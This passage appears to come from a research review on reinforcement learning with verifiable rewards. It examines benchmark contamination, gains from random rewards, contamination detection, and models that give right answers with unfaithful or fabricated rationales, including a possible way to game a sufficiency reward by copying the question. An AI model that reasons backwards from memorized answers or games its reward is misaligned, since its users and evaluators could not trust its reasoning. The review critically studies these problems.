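The model may also have already seen the reinforcement learning problems during pretraining or fine-tuning. This affects the training itself, because the model gets the same reward for remembering an answer as for deriving it.

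Wrong answer labels are a different problem. If the stored answer to 16/64 were 1/5, the checker would reward 1/5 and reject 1/4, whether or not the model had seen the question. Rad and colleagues point out that both human annotators and models introduce this noise when they write labels.

Several studies reported that reinforcement learning works about as well with incorrect labels as with correct ones. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) found that training data with supposedly all-wrong labels was contaminated with correct ones. After they removed the correct labels, a model trained on the wrong labels did 8–10% worse on maths benchmarks than one trained on clean data.

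### Completing half a question

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for memorized problems by cutting off the end of each question. One problem in MATH-500, a widely used sample of 500 MATH problems, asks how many whole numbers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B produced a different question about divisors. Nothing in the opening words suggests 2²⁴, so the problem was almost certainly in Qwen's training data.

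The table shows how often two models reproduced the rest of a question exactly from its first 60%.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the shortened MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On the newer LiveMathBench, Qwen scored 2% and Llama 1%.

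Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the test using only the first 80% of each question. Qwen2.5-32B answered 60% of the shortened MATH-500 questions correctly, but only one of the 30 from AIME 2025. Wen and colleagues' main evidence for better reasoning comes from this model. Its improvement on AIME 2025 is therefore hard to attribute to remembered test problems, but that explanation is harder to rule out for AIME 2024.

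The test is much better at proving exposure than at ruling it out. A model that can't finish a question may still have been trained on a reworded version, or have memorised the answer but not the question's exact wording.

### Gains from random rewards

The strongest reason to suspect memorization is that some models improve even when the reward is unrelated to the answer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, describes the best-known case. Training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, versus 29.1 with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

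Wu and colleagues saw the same pattern on MATH-500 and found that formatting explained part of it. The untrained Qwen model did much worse when the question was in a chat template, the markers that separate the user's text from the model's. The experiments used this template, so the starting score was too low, and much of the gain only recovered the accuracy the model already had without it.

To test the rewards on problems that no model could have memorized, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions, called RandomCalculation. One of its five-step problems is

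45² − (94/6) / ((76/4)/(19/5) − 35³) + 81²

The answer is about 8586.000365. A model would almost never match all the decimals, so a right-or-wrong reward would give it very little to learn from. The team used a graded reward instead:

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b|/|b|, 1)

Here a is the model's answer and b is the correct one. The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. An answer of 8586.5 gets 0.75, and 8000 gets 0.47.

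The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and, separately, on 700 ten-step problems. With accurate rewards, the model improved steadily on new problems and overtook the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, training was unstable, and the small gains on five-step problems faded on ten-step ones. When the team inverted the reward, so that better answers scored lower, performance collapsed.

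Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards help on MATH-500 mainly because of contamination. They reject the alternative explanation that Qwen is so good at maths that almost any training helps, since random rewards should then have helped on long decimal arithmetic too. The experiment doesn't fully separate these explanations, because long decimal arithmetic differs from competition maths in more than its novelty. Newly written problems in the style of MATH would have been a closer comparison.

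The graded reward is also a poor measure of reasoning. In the example above, a response that ignored the whole division would answer 8586 and still get a reward of 0.9998.

### How could a random reward help?

A random reward pushes any given response up as often as down. One proposed explanation for why it still has an overall effect is clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how far an update can move the model. With a typical limit of 20%, rewards stop raising a token's probability once it is 20% above its old value, and penalties stop lowering it once it is 20% below.

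For a token with a probability of 0.50, the clipping limits are 0.40 and 0.60. For a token at 0.85, the lower limit is 0.68, but the upper limit would be 1.02, which is above the maximum probability of 1. Clipping therefore restricts large falls in this token's probability but not rises. Wu and colleagues argue that the tokens of memorized answers are already likely, so random rewards make them even more likely. Tokens in the ten-step calculations typically have probabilities near 0.5, where the effects of the two limits roughly cancel out.

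Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, the upper clipping limit affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. They also calculate that the ordinary update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. That argument is weaker, because under random rewards the ordinary updates tend to cancel out over time, while a small bias can accumulate.

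Their own explanation is that stronger models lose less from random rewards. If n of G responses are right, the expected loss, compared with accurate rewards, is

n(G − n)/G

With 16 responses, this is 4 when eight are right and 1.75 when either 14 or only two are right. A smaller loss can explain why random rewards do less harm to a strong model, but not why its accuracy goes up.

Chen and colleagues found gains outside the Qwen-Math family. A Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's responses rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before training without clipping became unstable. They note that both the original Llama model and its teacher show contamination on MATH-500, so this gain doesn't rule out memorization. But a smaller Qwen-Math model that may also be contaminated didn't improve in the same way, so contamination alone does not guarantee a gain.

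*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that random rewards can help without memorized answers. The researchers trained versions of OLMo-2-7B, saved at different points in its pretraining, on newly generated arithmetic word problems. The version from the end of the main pretraining stage got 2.5% of the problems right before this training. Correct rewards raised its accuracy by 79.5 points on average, and random rewards raised it by 4.3.

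The result changed soon after the model's developers switched to more selective, task-focused data. Random rewards then raised the score from 13.5% by an average of 26.8 points. The effect varied widely across the eight runs, four of which ended between 59% and 77.5%. Across 12 versions from this later stage, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points in only three.

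Mao and colleagues also replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. In the best of 32 runs, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy never went above 23%. The model can't have been recalling answers to the training questions, because there were none. It more likely got better at using a skill it already had, although Mao and colleagues caution that the change could be as superficial as producing answers more reliably.

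Random rewards can therefore bring out skills a model already has, so memorization isn't needed to explain every gain. Memorization is still a plausible cause of part of Qwen's improvement on MATH-500, since the model can reproduce more than half of those questions from a fragment of each. The lack of improvement on AIME 2025 fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because those problems are also much harder.

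### Which layers changed?

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, searched Qwen2.5-Math-7B for a mechanism that retrieves memorized answers. They compared the original model with a version trained on spurious rewards (rewards unrelated to sound reasoning). As training with incorrect rewards continued, the model got better at predicting the correct MATH-500 answers but worse at predicting the full text of the problems. Llama and OLMo models got worse at predicting both.

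Yan and colleagues copied the trained model's internal activity into the original model, one layer at a time, and checked whether the new right answers appeared. They often did when the copied layer was layer 20 or earlier, but much less often when it was layer 21 or later. The team used this result and other measurements to propose that layers 18 to 20 trigger recall and that later layers, starting with 21 and 22, adapt to the signal.

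They tested the idea by restoring the original weights in part of each layer. The table shows accuracy on problems they classed as leaked.

| Model | MATH-500 | Minerva |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78% | 50% |
| After spurious-reward training | 98% | 88% |
| Trained, with layers 18–20 restored | 86% | 72% |
| Trained, with layers 21–22 restored | 92% | 78% |

On LiveMathBench, the clean comparison set, accuracy stayed at 70% throughout. Keeping the trained weights only in layers 18 to 22 gave 46% on Minerva, below the original model's score, so these layers cannot produce the gain by themselves.

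In another test, the team changed the activity of selected neurons in layer 18. Turning them down lowered accuracy on the contaminated sets by 3.8 points and turning them up raised it by 4.4, with no consistent effect on the clean set. The team chose the neurons partly because they favoured the tokens of the correct answer, so the rise would be weak evidence without the comparison with the clean set.

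Yan and colleagues then built a detector for suspected recall, which halves the activity of 50 neurons in layer 19 when it flags a problem. They applied it to 128 MATH-500 problems that the model had got right only after training. It flagged 79 of them, and 19 of the 128 answers became wrong again. It flagged no problems from AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench. This selective effect is good evidence of a difference between the old and new problems, but 85% of the 128 suspect answers stayed correct.

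The study's main weakness is how it identifies leaked problems. Yan and colleagues count a problem as leaked if the original model got it wrong and the trained model got it right, but learning a format or a better method would produce the same pattern. This seems to have happened. In the first row of the table, the original model scored 78% on MATH-500 problems it had supposedly failed, so many of those failures probably came from the prompt or from chance in sampling.

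The label is particularly doubtful for Minerva, where Wu and colleagues found that the same model could complete only 0.4% of the questions. The experiments show that layers 18 to 20 matter for the new right answers. The claim that the model memorised those answers is reasonably well supported for MATH-500 but not for Minerva.

### Right answers without a rationale

A model that has memorized an answer should be able to produce it without working through the problem. Mang and colleagues used this idea to investigate miracle steps, a category in their classification of flawed positives in which the model jumps to a correct result without explanation. They made their 4-billion-parameter model give only a final answer and collected its 64 most probable answers to each problem.

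The correct answer was among the 64 for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other kinds of flawed positive. Across the four full benchmarks, the figure ranged from 33% to 73%. Mang and colleagues classified only 21 responses as miracle steps, so about four problems could account for the difference between 83% and 63%.

Blind guessing can't explain the results, because 64 numbers chosen at random from 0 to 999 would include a given AIME answer only 6.4% of the time. The competition problems weren't easy either, as the model solved fewer than 20% of them on its first attempt, even with a rationale. Success rates were also similar on OlympiadBench, where many answers are formulas or sets of numbers, which are harder to guess.

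An educated guess is harder to rule out. For an AIME problem whose answer is 809, the candidates included 807, 808 and 810, which looks more like estimation than recall. They also included 1012 and 1350, although no AIME answer exceeds 999. For another problem, whose answer is 540, most of the published candidates were multiples of 60. A well-remembered answer should be near the top of the list, but the test counts any position up to 64.

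Mang and colleagues call memorization a likely contributor, which is a fair reading.

### A leak planted on purpose

All these studies had to infer what the models had seen, but Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) controlled it in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*. They continued the pretraining of four Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models (0.5 to 4 billion parameters) on 25 billion tokens. In one version of each model, they mixed five copies of the test problems from GSM8K and MBPP, a set of programming tasks, into the first 2 billion tokens. They then trained both versions with either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO, using separate training problems that contained no leaked test problems.

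The leak raised scores at first. The advantage had almost disappeared by the end of pretraining, but further training brought it back. In nearly every case, the contaminated model ended more than 2 points ahead of the clean one on the leaked tests, and in one case 4 points ahead.

After supervised fine-tuning, the extra advantage was limited to the leaked tests. After GRPO, the contaminated models also did better on GSMPlus, a set of modified GSM8K problems, and on HumanEval, a different set of programming tasks. Among the larger GRPO-trained models, the advantage was about as large on GSMPlus as on GSM8K. Kocyigit and Yildirim suggest that GRPO turned some of the leaked material into more general skills.

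This is evidence against the view that reinforcement learning on a contaminated model only retrieves stored answers. A model can learn methods from test problems as well as memorize their answers.

The evidence for general skills is limited, though. GSMPlus isn't independent of the leak, because it consists of edited GSM8K problems. HumanEval is a better test, but Kocyigit and Yildirim reported coding results only for the larger models. The leaked problems also used the exact prompt from the later evaluation, which they suspect contributed to the gain. Their error bars don't include the variation between training runs, which matters for differences of 2 to 4 points. They also measured only accuracy, not the quality of the rationales.

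Because the GRPO problems were new, the experiment also can't show what happens when a model practises on problems it already knows. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, put benchmark questions into the training data. When they added the questions and worked solutions to supervised fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 8.8 points higher on six benchmarks than it did after clean fine-tuning. When they instead added the questions to a short GRPO run after clean fine-tuning, the model averaged 39.7%, compared with 40.5% after a clean GRPO run.

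The difference makes sense because training on an outcome reward never exposes the model to a worked solution. Longer training, with many passes over the same questions, could still lead to memorization.

### Why is contamination hard to detect after reinforcement learning?

Most developers don't publish their full training data, so outsiders have to look for signs of contamination in the model's behaviour. Most detectors measure how well the model predicts a text. This works after pretraining or supervised fine-tuning because both train the model to reproduce particular texts. Reinforcement learning instead rewards responses that the model generates itself, so there may be no fixed text that it learns to predict. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that existing detectors did little better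 than guessing when the contamination came from reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning can also hide an earlier leak. Wang and colleagues could detect leaked benchmark questions fairly well after supervised fine-tuning, but less well after GRPO, even when the GRPO data was clean. The model had become more confident on both seen and unseen questions, which made them harder to tell apart. It still benefited from the leak, averaging 45.6% on the benchmarks, compared with 40.5% for a model with no leak.

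Tao and colleagues propose asking the model to solve a problem, then showing it that solution and asking for a different one. If its uncertainty rises and falls in nearly the same pattern both times, it may be stuck on a line of reasoning that earned rewards in training. This method worked better than the older detectors, but a model could also repeat itself because the problem has only one natural solution.

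*LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) looks at the model's internal activity instead. The method blanks out key information in a question and measures whether the activity changes more than it does for similar questions. For one model, it identified 46% of the seen problems while wrongly flagging 5% of the unseen ones. The seen problems came from the model's training set and the unseen ones from AIME 2026, so the method may have partly detected the difference between the two sources. There were only 30 problems of each kind, so the 5% amounts to just one or two false alarms.

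## Does outcome-only training on contaminated data make rationales worse?

Kocyigit and Yildirim planted a leak, but they used new problems for reinforcement learning and measured only accuracy. Testing whether contamination damages rationales requires leaking the reinforcement learning questions themselves and rating the reasoning. Lin, Zhang and Feng (2026) did both in *To Reason or to Fabricate*. A judge model preferred the rationales their model wrote before outcome-only training to those it wrote afterwards. This is the most direct test so far, but it doesn't separate the effect of the leak from that of reinforcement learning.

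### Planting the leak

Lin and colleagues argue that developers often train on questions the model has already seen, because popular reinforcement learning collections reuse public problems. The DeepScaleR maths collection, for example, includes AIME problems from 1984 to 2023.

To create this overlap on purpose, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B in three steps:

1. They took questions from DeepScaleR and from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. They dropped every question that the original model solved in more than half of its attempts, which left about 5,000 in each subject.
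2. They fine-tuned the model to give the final answers to these questions without any reasoning. They added worked rationales for 20% of the data so that the model would not stop reasoning altogether.
3. They trained it with GRPO on the same questions, rewarding only correct answers and the required format.

After the second step, the model may have memorized answers to questions it cannot reliably solve. In terms of Wen and colleagues' theorem, memorization should raise β, the chance of a right answer after an incorrect rationale, without making correct rationales more common.

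Outcome-only training still helped on questions outside the leak. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on held-out MedQA questions rose from 49.5% to 61.2%, and its average over six medical tests rose from 47.4% to 53.0%. On TheoremQA, a set of questions about applying theorems, the version trained on mathematics rose from 39.6% to 42.4%. The model had not seen the answers to these questions in the second step, so the third step must have done more than strengthen its memory of the leaked answers.

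### What the judge preferred

Lin and colleagues then sampled correct responses to the MedQA training questions from the model after outcome-only training. Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the rationales with those of the supervised baseline, which is the same model after the second step, and judged them worse. Lin and colleagues plot the win and loss rates and call the decline notable, but they don't give a number in the text.

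The paper's prompt for pairwise judging asks which rationale is more rigorous overall. It promises five criteria but lists four:

- The steps follow from one another without jumps or contradictions.
- Claims have support, so no number appears from nowhere and the rationale doesn't work backwards from the answer.
- The medical facts are true, and the reasoning follows clinical guidelines.
- The explanation is deep and clear, without unnecessary length.

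A second prompt scores a single rationale on accuracy, knowledge, calculation, logic and assertions. A rationale fails on knowledge if it gets a medical fact wrong, on logic if it draws a conclusion from too little evidence, and on assertions if it abruptly states the right answer. The assertions test is therefore similar to a check for miracle steps. The paper doesn't report separate scores on these dimensions before and after reinforcement learning, so we don't know which kinds of flaw became more common.

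In one published response, a model gave the right answer with badly flawed reasoning after outcome-only training. The question describes a four-year-old girl with long coughing fits that end in vomiting and asks which medium would grow the bacterium responsible. She has whooping cough, caused by *Bordetella pertussis*, which grows on Regan-Lowe medium. The model chose Regan-Lowe but named *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* as the cause. It attributed the toxin mechanism of whooping cough to *Pseudomonas* and falsely claimed that laboratories use Regan-Lowe medium to isolate it.

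Lin and colleagues say that the model was rationalizing a memorized answer, but the question comes from the validation set, so the planted leak did not include it. The model may have met the question during pretraining or associated the symptoms with the medium. A flawed rationale behind a right answer isn't in itself a sign of memorization, since Puduppully and colleagues found many such rationales in models trained only on valid rationales for computer-generated problems.

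The paper's example of a reliable alternative, a response from a model trained with its proposed method, also contains errors. It names the bacterium correctly but gives pertactin, a different protein, as another name for pertussis toxin.

### Is the leak to blame?

A fair test of the leak's effect would compare two models that differ only in whether they had already seen the reinforcement learning questions. Lin and colleagues did not rate rationales from the kind of model in the last row.

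| Model | Fine-tuned on answers to | Reinforcement learning on | Rationales rated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | Set 1 | None | Yes |
| Model with overlap | Set 1 | Set 1 | Yes, and worse than the baseline |
| Clean control | Set 2 | Set 1 | No |

If the model with overlap wrote worse rationales than the clean control, the leak would be responsible. Reinforcement learning on medical questions would be the cause if both were equally bad. The clean control also has to be fine-tuned on bare answers to other questions, because training on answers without reasoning could weaken a model's rationales on every question.

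*CLARITY* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence about what happens without a planted leak. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on MedQA and on Chinese legal exam questions. DeepSeek-V3 judged whether the options each rationale endorsed matched the final answer. The last two rows of the table follow from the published percentages.

| | Medicine, before | Medicine, after | Law, before | Law, after |
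|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.4% | 63.6% | 29.3% | 58.5% |
| Consistent, all responses | 88.7% | 81.3% | 92.3% | 69.3% |
| Consistent, right answers only | 86% | 91% | 97% | 77% |
| Consistent, wrong answers only | 91% | 65% | 90% | 58% |

Overall consistency fell in both subjects. In law, the increase in contradictions came mainly from answers that included only some of the several options the rationale endorsed, or that gave an option it had not endorsed.

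In medicine, consistency fell only among wrong answers and rose among right ones. Gemini compared rationales behind right answers, so the fall in medical consistency can't explain its preference. But consistency is a narrow measure. The whooping-cough rationale would count as consistent because its reasoning supports its final answer, Regan-Lowe.

Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical-R1*, measured something closer to the flaws in that rationale. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on MedQA and used judge models to count the medical claims in each response. After outcome-only GRPO, accuracy rose from 42.0% to 50.4%, but the average number of unsupported or invented claims per response also rose, from 0.69 to 1.21. Accurate, relevant claims rose only from 6.38 to 6.85, so longer responses don't explain the increase. On MedMCQA, which the model had not trained on, unsupported claims rose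 from 0.40 to 0.85.

Outcome-only training can therefore make medical rationales less factual even when nobody has deliberately taught the model the answers, although the model may already have seen some MedQA questions, which have been public for years. Some of the decline that Lin and colleagues found may have the same cause.

Gu and colleagues also nearly ran the clean control. They fine-tuned a model on DeepSeek-R1's rationales for half of the MedQA training questions, then used the other half for GRPO. After GRPO, the model made 0.81 unsupported claims per response. But the published results don't include the fine-tuned model before GRPO, so they don't show whether its rationales got better or worse.

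### Selection, style and a single judge

Rating only the rationales that come with right answers can make reasoning seem to get worse when it hasn't. If the model memorizes the answers, it may write as many sound rationales as before, but more of the unsound ones now come with a right answer. For example, if 30% of rationales are sound both before and after training, and the chance that a sound rationale comes with a right answer (α) stays at 0.9, then raising that chance for unsound rationales (β) from 0.20 to 0.95 lowers the share of right answers that have a sound rationale from about 66% to 29%.

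This effect could explain part of Gemini's preference if the baseline's responses were also all correct, but the paper doesn't make clear whether they were. If some were wrong, the comparison favoured the model after outcome-only training, which makes its losses more convincing. Rating all responses from both models, right and wrong, would settle this.

Style is another possible explanation. The supervised baseline had just learned to imitate worked rationales, and an outcome reward does nothing to preserve their style. The pairwise prompt also rewards depth, so a judge could mark down a shorter rationale that contained no error. The paper doesn't report the lengths of the rationales in this comparison. One could check by comparing only pairs of similar length, or by first having a model rewrite both rationales in the same style.

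All the quality ratings come from Gemini. The paper also treats Gemini's labels as correct when it tests smaller judges, and it doesn't compare those labels with doctors' labels. A strong model should detect that Regan-Lowe medium isn't for *Pseudomonas*, but detecting subtler medical errors requires an expert.

### Hints as a stand-in for memory

Researchers can't easily make a model use or ignore a memorized answer, so Lin and colleagues simulate memorization by giving the model the answer. They tell it to answer first and explain afterwards, fill in the correct answer, and let the model write the rationale. They use these hinted rationales as a proxy for what a contaminated model writes, and their proposed training method rewards a model for doing better than the hinted rationales.

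Gemini rated the hinted rationales even lower, relative to the supervised baseline, than those the model wrote after outcome-only training. To compare the two kinds of rationale further, Lin and colleagues measured how often the verdicts on different quality dimensions agreed. High agreement between two dimensions means that a rationale that fails on one usually fails on the other.

| Pair of dimensions | Hinted | After outcome-only training |
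|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and knowledge | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Accuracy and logic | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy and assertions | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Knowledge and logic | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Knowledge and assertions | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Logic and assertions | 0.84 | 0.84 |

They conclude that flaws cluster more under hinting, so a rationale tends to have either no flaws or several. This would make hinted rationales easier to judge, because noticing one flaw is enough to reject a rationale.

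The evidence for clustering is weak. Two of the six differences are 0.01 or less, and only one is above 0.07. Agreement can also rise without any clustering. Suppose two flaws occur independently, each in half of all rationales. The verdicts on the two flaws then agree 50% of the time. If each flaw occurs in 70% of rationales instead, the verdicts agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), although the flaws are still independent.

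The accuracy rows are also puzzling. Hinted responses start with the correct answer, so nearly all of them should pass on accuracy. If agreement means the share of responses with the same verdict on both dimensions, the first three rows would show that 67% of hinted rationales passed on knowledge, 74% on logic and 76% on assertions. If the other responses were also all correct, their pass rates would be 55%, 70% and 75%. The hinted rationales would then be better, which contradicts Gemini's pairwise verdicts. The second column probably includes wrong answers, in which case the two columns describe different kinds of sample.

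A hint would differ from a memory even if the error patterns matched perfectly. The hint is certain and always correct, while a memory can be partial or wrong. The hinted model also has to justify an answer it has already given, whereas a model that remembers an answer may still try to derive it and use the memory as a check.

If a model has seen the full solution and not only the answer, it can write a sound rationale from memory. Lin and colleagues mostly leaked bare answers, so both their leak and their hints resemble the kind of contamination most likely to produce bad rationales.

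### Does the model retrieve the answer first?

Lin and colleagues propose that a model recalls the answer to a familiar question and then writes a rationale to fit it. Reinforcement learning would strengthen this pattern because recall is easier to learn than deduction. They tested the idea in two ways.

The first was the logit lens, which converts the activity in a model's intermediate layers into word probabilities, as if each layer were the last. After reinforcement learning, the correct answer had a much higher probability in the early layers throughout the response. The model therefore seems to have the answer available before it has written much reasoning.

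A model can have an answer available without relying on it. Cutting the rationale short and making the model answer at once, as Yu and colleagues did, would show whether the answer depends on the rationale. The paper also doesn't describe the same measurement on new questions, where reinforcement learning might have a similar effect. Its emphasis on early layers doesn't fit easily with the work of Yan and colleagues, who placed the trigger for recall in layers 18 to 20 of a related 28-layer model. The models and training differ, so both results could be right.

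The second test asks whether the answer is easier to predict from the rationale, or the rationale from the answer. Let A be the answer and R the rationale, and let K be the negative log probability that the model gives to a text, so that a surprising text has a high K. For each correct response, the paper calculates

Δ = [K(A) + K(R | A)] − [K(R) + K(A | R)]

Every term is also conditional on the question. The first bracket is the model's total surprise when the answer comes first, and the second is the total when the rationale comes first. Lin and colleagues interpret a positive Δ as a sign that the answer follows from the reasoning, and a negative Δ as a sign that the reasoning follows from the answer.

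| Qwen2.5-7B | Δ on MATH-500 | Δ on DeepScaleR (leaked) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 13.72 | 14.84 |
| After fine-tuning | 6.92 | 6.08 |
| After reinforcement learning | 4.28 | 0.93 |

On the leaked problems, the average Δ fell almost to zero. Lin and colleagues infer that the model still solves about half of these problems properly and works backwards from a remembered answer on the other half. The average can't establish this, because Δ could be near zero on every problem, or strongly positive on a few and slightly negative on the rest.

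Δ is also a doubtful measure of cause and effect. By the rules of probability, P(A) × P(R | A) and P(R) × P(A | R) both equal P(A, R). If a model's predictions were fully consistent, the two brackets would be equal and Δ would be zero, regardless of whether A caused R or R caused A. Δ differs from zero only because the model predicts text better in one order than in the other, and training can change this.

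Fine-tuning on bare answers gave the model practice in answering immediately, which probably explains why Δ had already fallen by half or more on both sets before reinforcement learning began. Reinforcement learning then lowered it by another 5.15 on the leaked problems and 2.64 on MATH-500. The extra fall of about 2.5 on the leaked problems might be due to retrieval. But these were also the problems used in reinforcement learning, so training on them could have produced the extra fall without any leak.

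MATH-500 was outside the planted leak, but the original model may have seen it before reinforcement learning, so it isn't a clean comparison. The paper calls it uncontaminated, yet the appendix lists MATH among the sources that models have often seen before that stage, citing Wu and colleagues' completion test.

A model can also reach an answer more easily because it has got better at using a skill. Mao and colleagues trained two versions of OLMo-2-7B on the same responses, with the same random rewards, and tested both on newly generated arithmetic problems. When the later version had written the responses, it gained 13.7 percentage points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. There were no leaked answers to recall, so the difference must come from what each version could already do.

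### Would the result hold in mathematics?

The rationale ratings come from medicine and the measurements of Δ come from mathematics, so the paper doesn't show, for either subject, both that the model retrieves answers and that its rationales get worse.

The answer check is weak for multiple-choice medical questions, and a leak makes it even easier to pass. Even without a leak, a model can pass by guessing, eliminating options or recognizing that a term goes with a disease, and a false statement about a toxin often doesn't change its choice.

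Most maths problems in DeepScaleR need a specific answer that is hard to guess, so a leak weakens the answer check more than it does in medicine. Contamination could therefore do more harm in mathematics, at least on problems where the model remembers the answer but not the solution.

The flaws would also differ. The whooping-cough rationale mainly contains false facts, while the flawed maths rationales that Mang and colleagues collected mainly contain invalid or missing steps. Even if we found that training increases false facts, we would learn little about its effect on invalid or missing steps.

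### Evidence from the second half of 2026

No published study seems to have repeated the experiment by early December 2026. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) come fairly close in *FaithMed*. They trained medical models that can search for evidence, and outcome-only GRPO raised average accuracy from 38.6% to 41.0% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 52.5% to 56.5% for a 4-billion-parameter one. They also scored how well models find, assess and apply evidence, but their table of these scores omits the models trained only on outcomes.

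*LUMOS* (2026) reports a result that seems to conflict with the retrieval account. After reinforcement learning with answer checking, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 74.27% of unseen GSM8K test problems but only 66.56% of problems from MetaMath, a collection it had already seen. After supervised fine-tuning alone, it solved 17.75% of the unseen problems and 20.06% of the seen ones. If reinforcement learning mainly strengthened recall, accuracy should have risen most on the seen problems. However, the two collections may differ in difficulty, and accuracy doesn't show whether the rationales were sound.

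Familiar material may also limit what a model learns, even when the model doesn't recall the answers. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) argues that habits from pretraining limit what a model explores during reinforcement learning. Where the model already does well, as it often does on easier maths problems, long training may add little or even reduce the range of problems it can solve. The paper measures that range rather than the quality of rationales, but it suggests that future experiments could compare leaked questions with new ones the model finds equally easy, to separate the effect of knowing the answer from that of knowing the type of problem.

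## Which changes to training keep rationales sound?

When a model can find the answer from memory or by a shortcut, rewarding only the answer does not favour a sound rationale. Most proposed remedies either show the model good rationales before reinforcement learning or make the rationale count towards the reward. They differ a good deal in cost and in who or what judges the rationales.

### Good examples before reinforcement learning

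The easiest remedy is to fine-tune the model on a few worked solutions first. Yu and colleagues tried this on eight of their puzzles, including the small sudokus and futoshiki. On all eight, outcome-only training had left both causal importance (how far the answer depends on the rationale) and sufficiency (whether a reader can get an answer from the rationale alone) close to zero. They instructed OpenAI's o3-mini to write the solutions and explain each step as a teacher would. They then fine-tuned the model on the reasoning but not the final answers, and ran GRPO as before. The table gives approximate averages at the end of training.

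| Worked solutions | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without examples and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets of examples. A few examples may have made step-by-step work common enough for the answer reward to reinforce it. Wen and colleagues gave much the same reason for fine-tuning first.

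The new rationales were more informative but not necessarily correct. In one published example, the model transforms a matrix one operation at a time and writes out each result. As printed, the example contains a copying mistake. Cropping the row 5 5 8 to its last two numbers gives 5 8, but the final matrix has 5 5. Neither measure tests for such errors. The method also requires a person or a stronger model that can already do the task, and the trained model may learn that teacher's mistakes.

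### Adding a score for the rationale

Yu and colleagues also tried a remedy that needs no worked solutions. They added one of their two measures to the reward for the answer:

reward = answer score + sufficiency

or

reward = answer score + causal importance

To save computation, they measured causal importance at ten points in the rationale instead of after every token. Measuring sufficiency required two verdicts from GPT-4o-mini on every response, so they sampled four responses per question instead of eight. Rewarding either measure generally raised both, and final accuracy was about the same as with outcome-only training, although accuracy rose more slowly at first in extra runs with the causal-importance reward.

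A model could earn the sufficiency reward by copying the question into its rationale, because the verifier would then see the question either way. To test for this, the team also measured sufficiency after deleting any paraphrase of the question from the rationale. Sufficiency still rose, so copying doesn't explain the whole gain.

A harder problem is that GPT-4o-mini both supplied the reward and scored the resulting rationales. A second verifier, GPT-4.1-mini, gave nearly identical scores (a correlation of 0.97), but that comparison seems to cover only outcome-only training, where GPT-4o-mini's scores did not affect the reward. Scoring the rationales from the rewarded training with another verifier would be a better test.

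Rewarding causal importance may also discourage a model from checking its answer, because causal importance is low when the model works out the answer early and spends the rest of the rationale checking it. The reward may partly favour length too, since longer rationales tended to have higher causal importance in a model with 1.5 billion parameters (a correlation of 0.7).

### Multiplying instead of adding

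A sum and a product treat right answers with bad reasoning very differently. Suppose a scorer rates the rationales of three responses to the 16/64 question from 0 to 1.

| Response | Rationale score | Answer only | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divides by 16 and answers 1/4 | 1.0 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Strikes out the sixes and answers 1/4 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Divides by 16, then miscopies the result as 1/5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

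Under the sum, striking out the sixes still earns more than the careful response with a copying mistake, while under the product it earns very little. But the product is zero for every wrong answer, so the model learns nothing from a group with no right answers, whereas the sum would still give the better attempts more reward.

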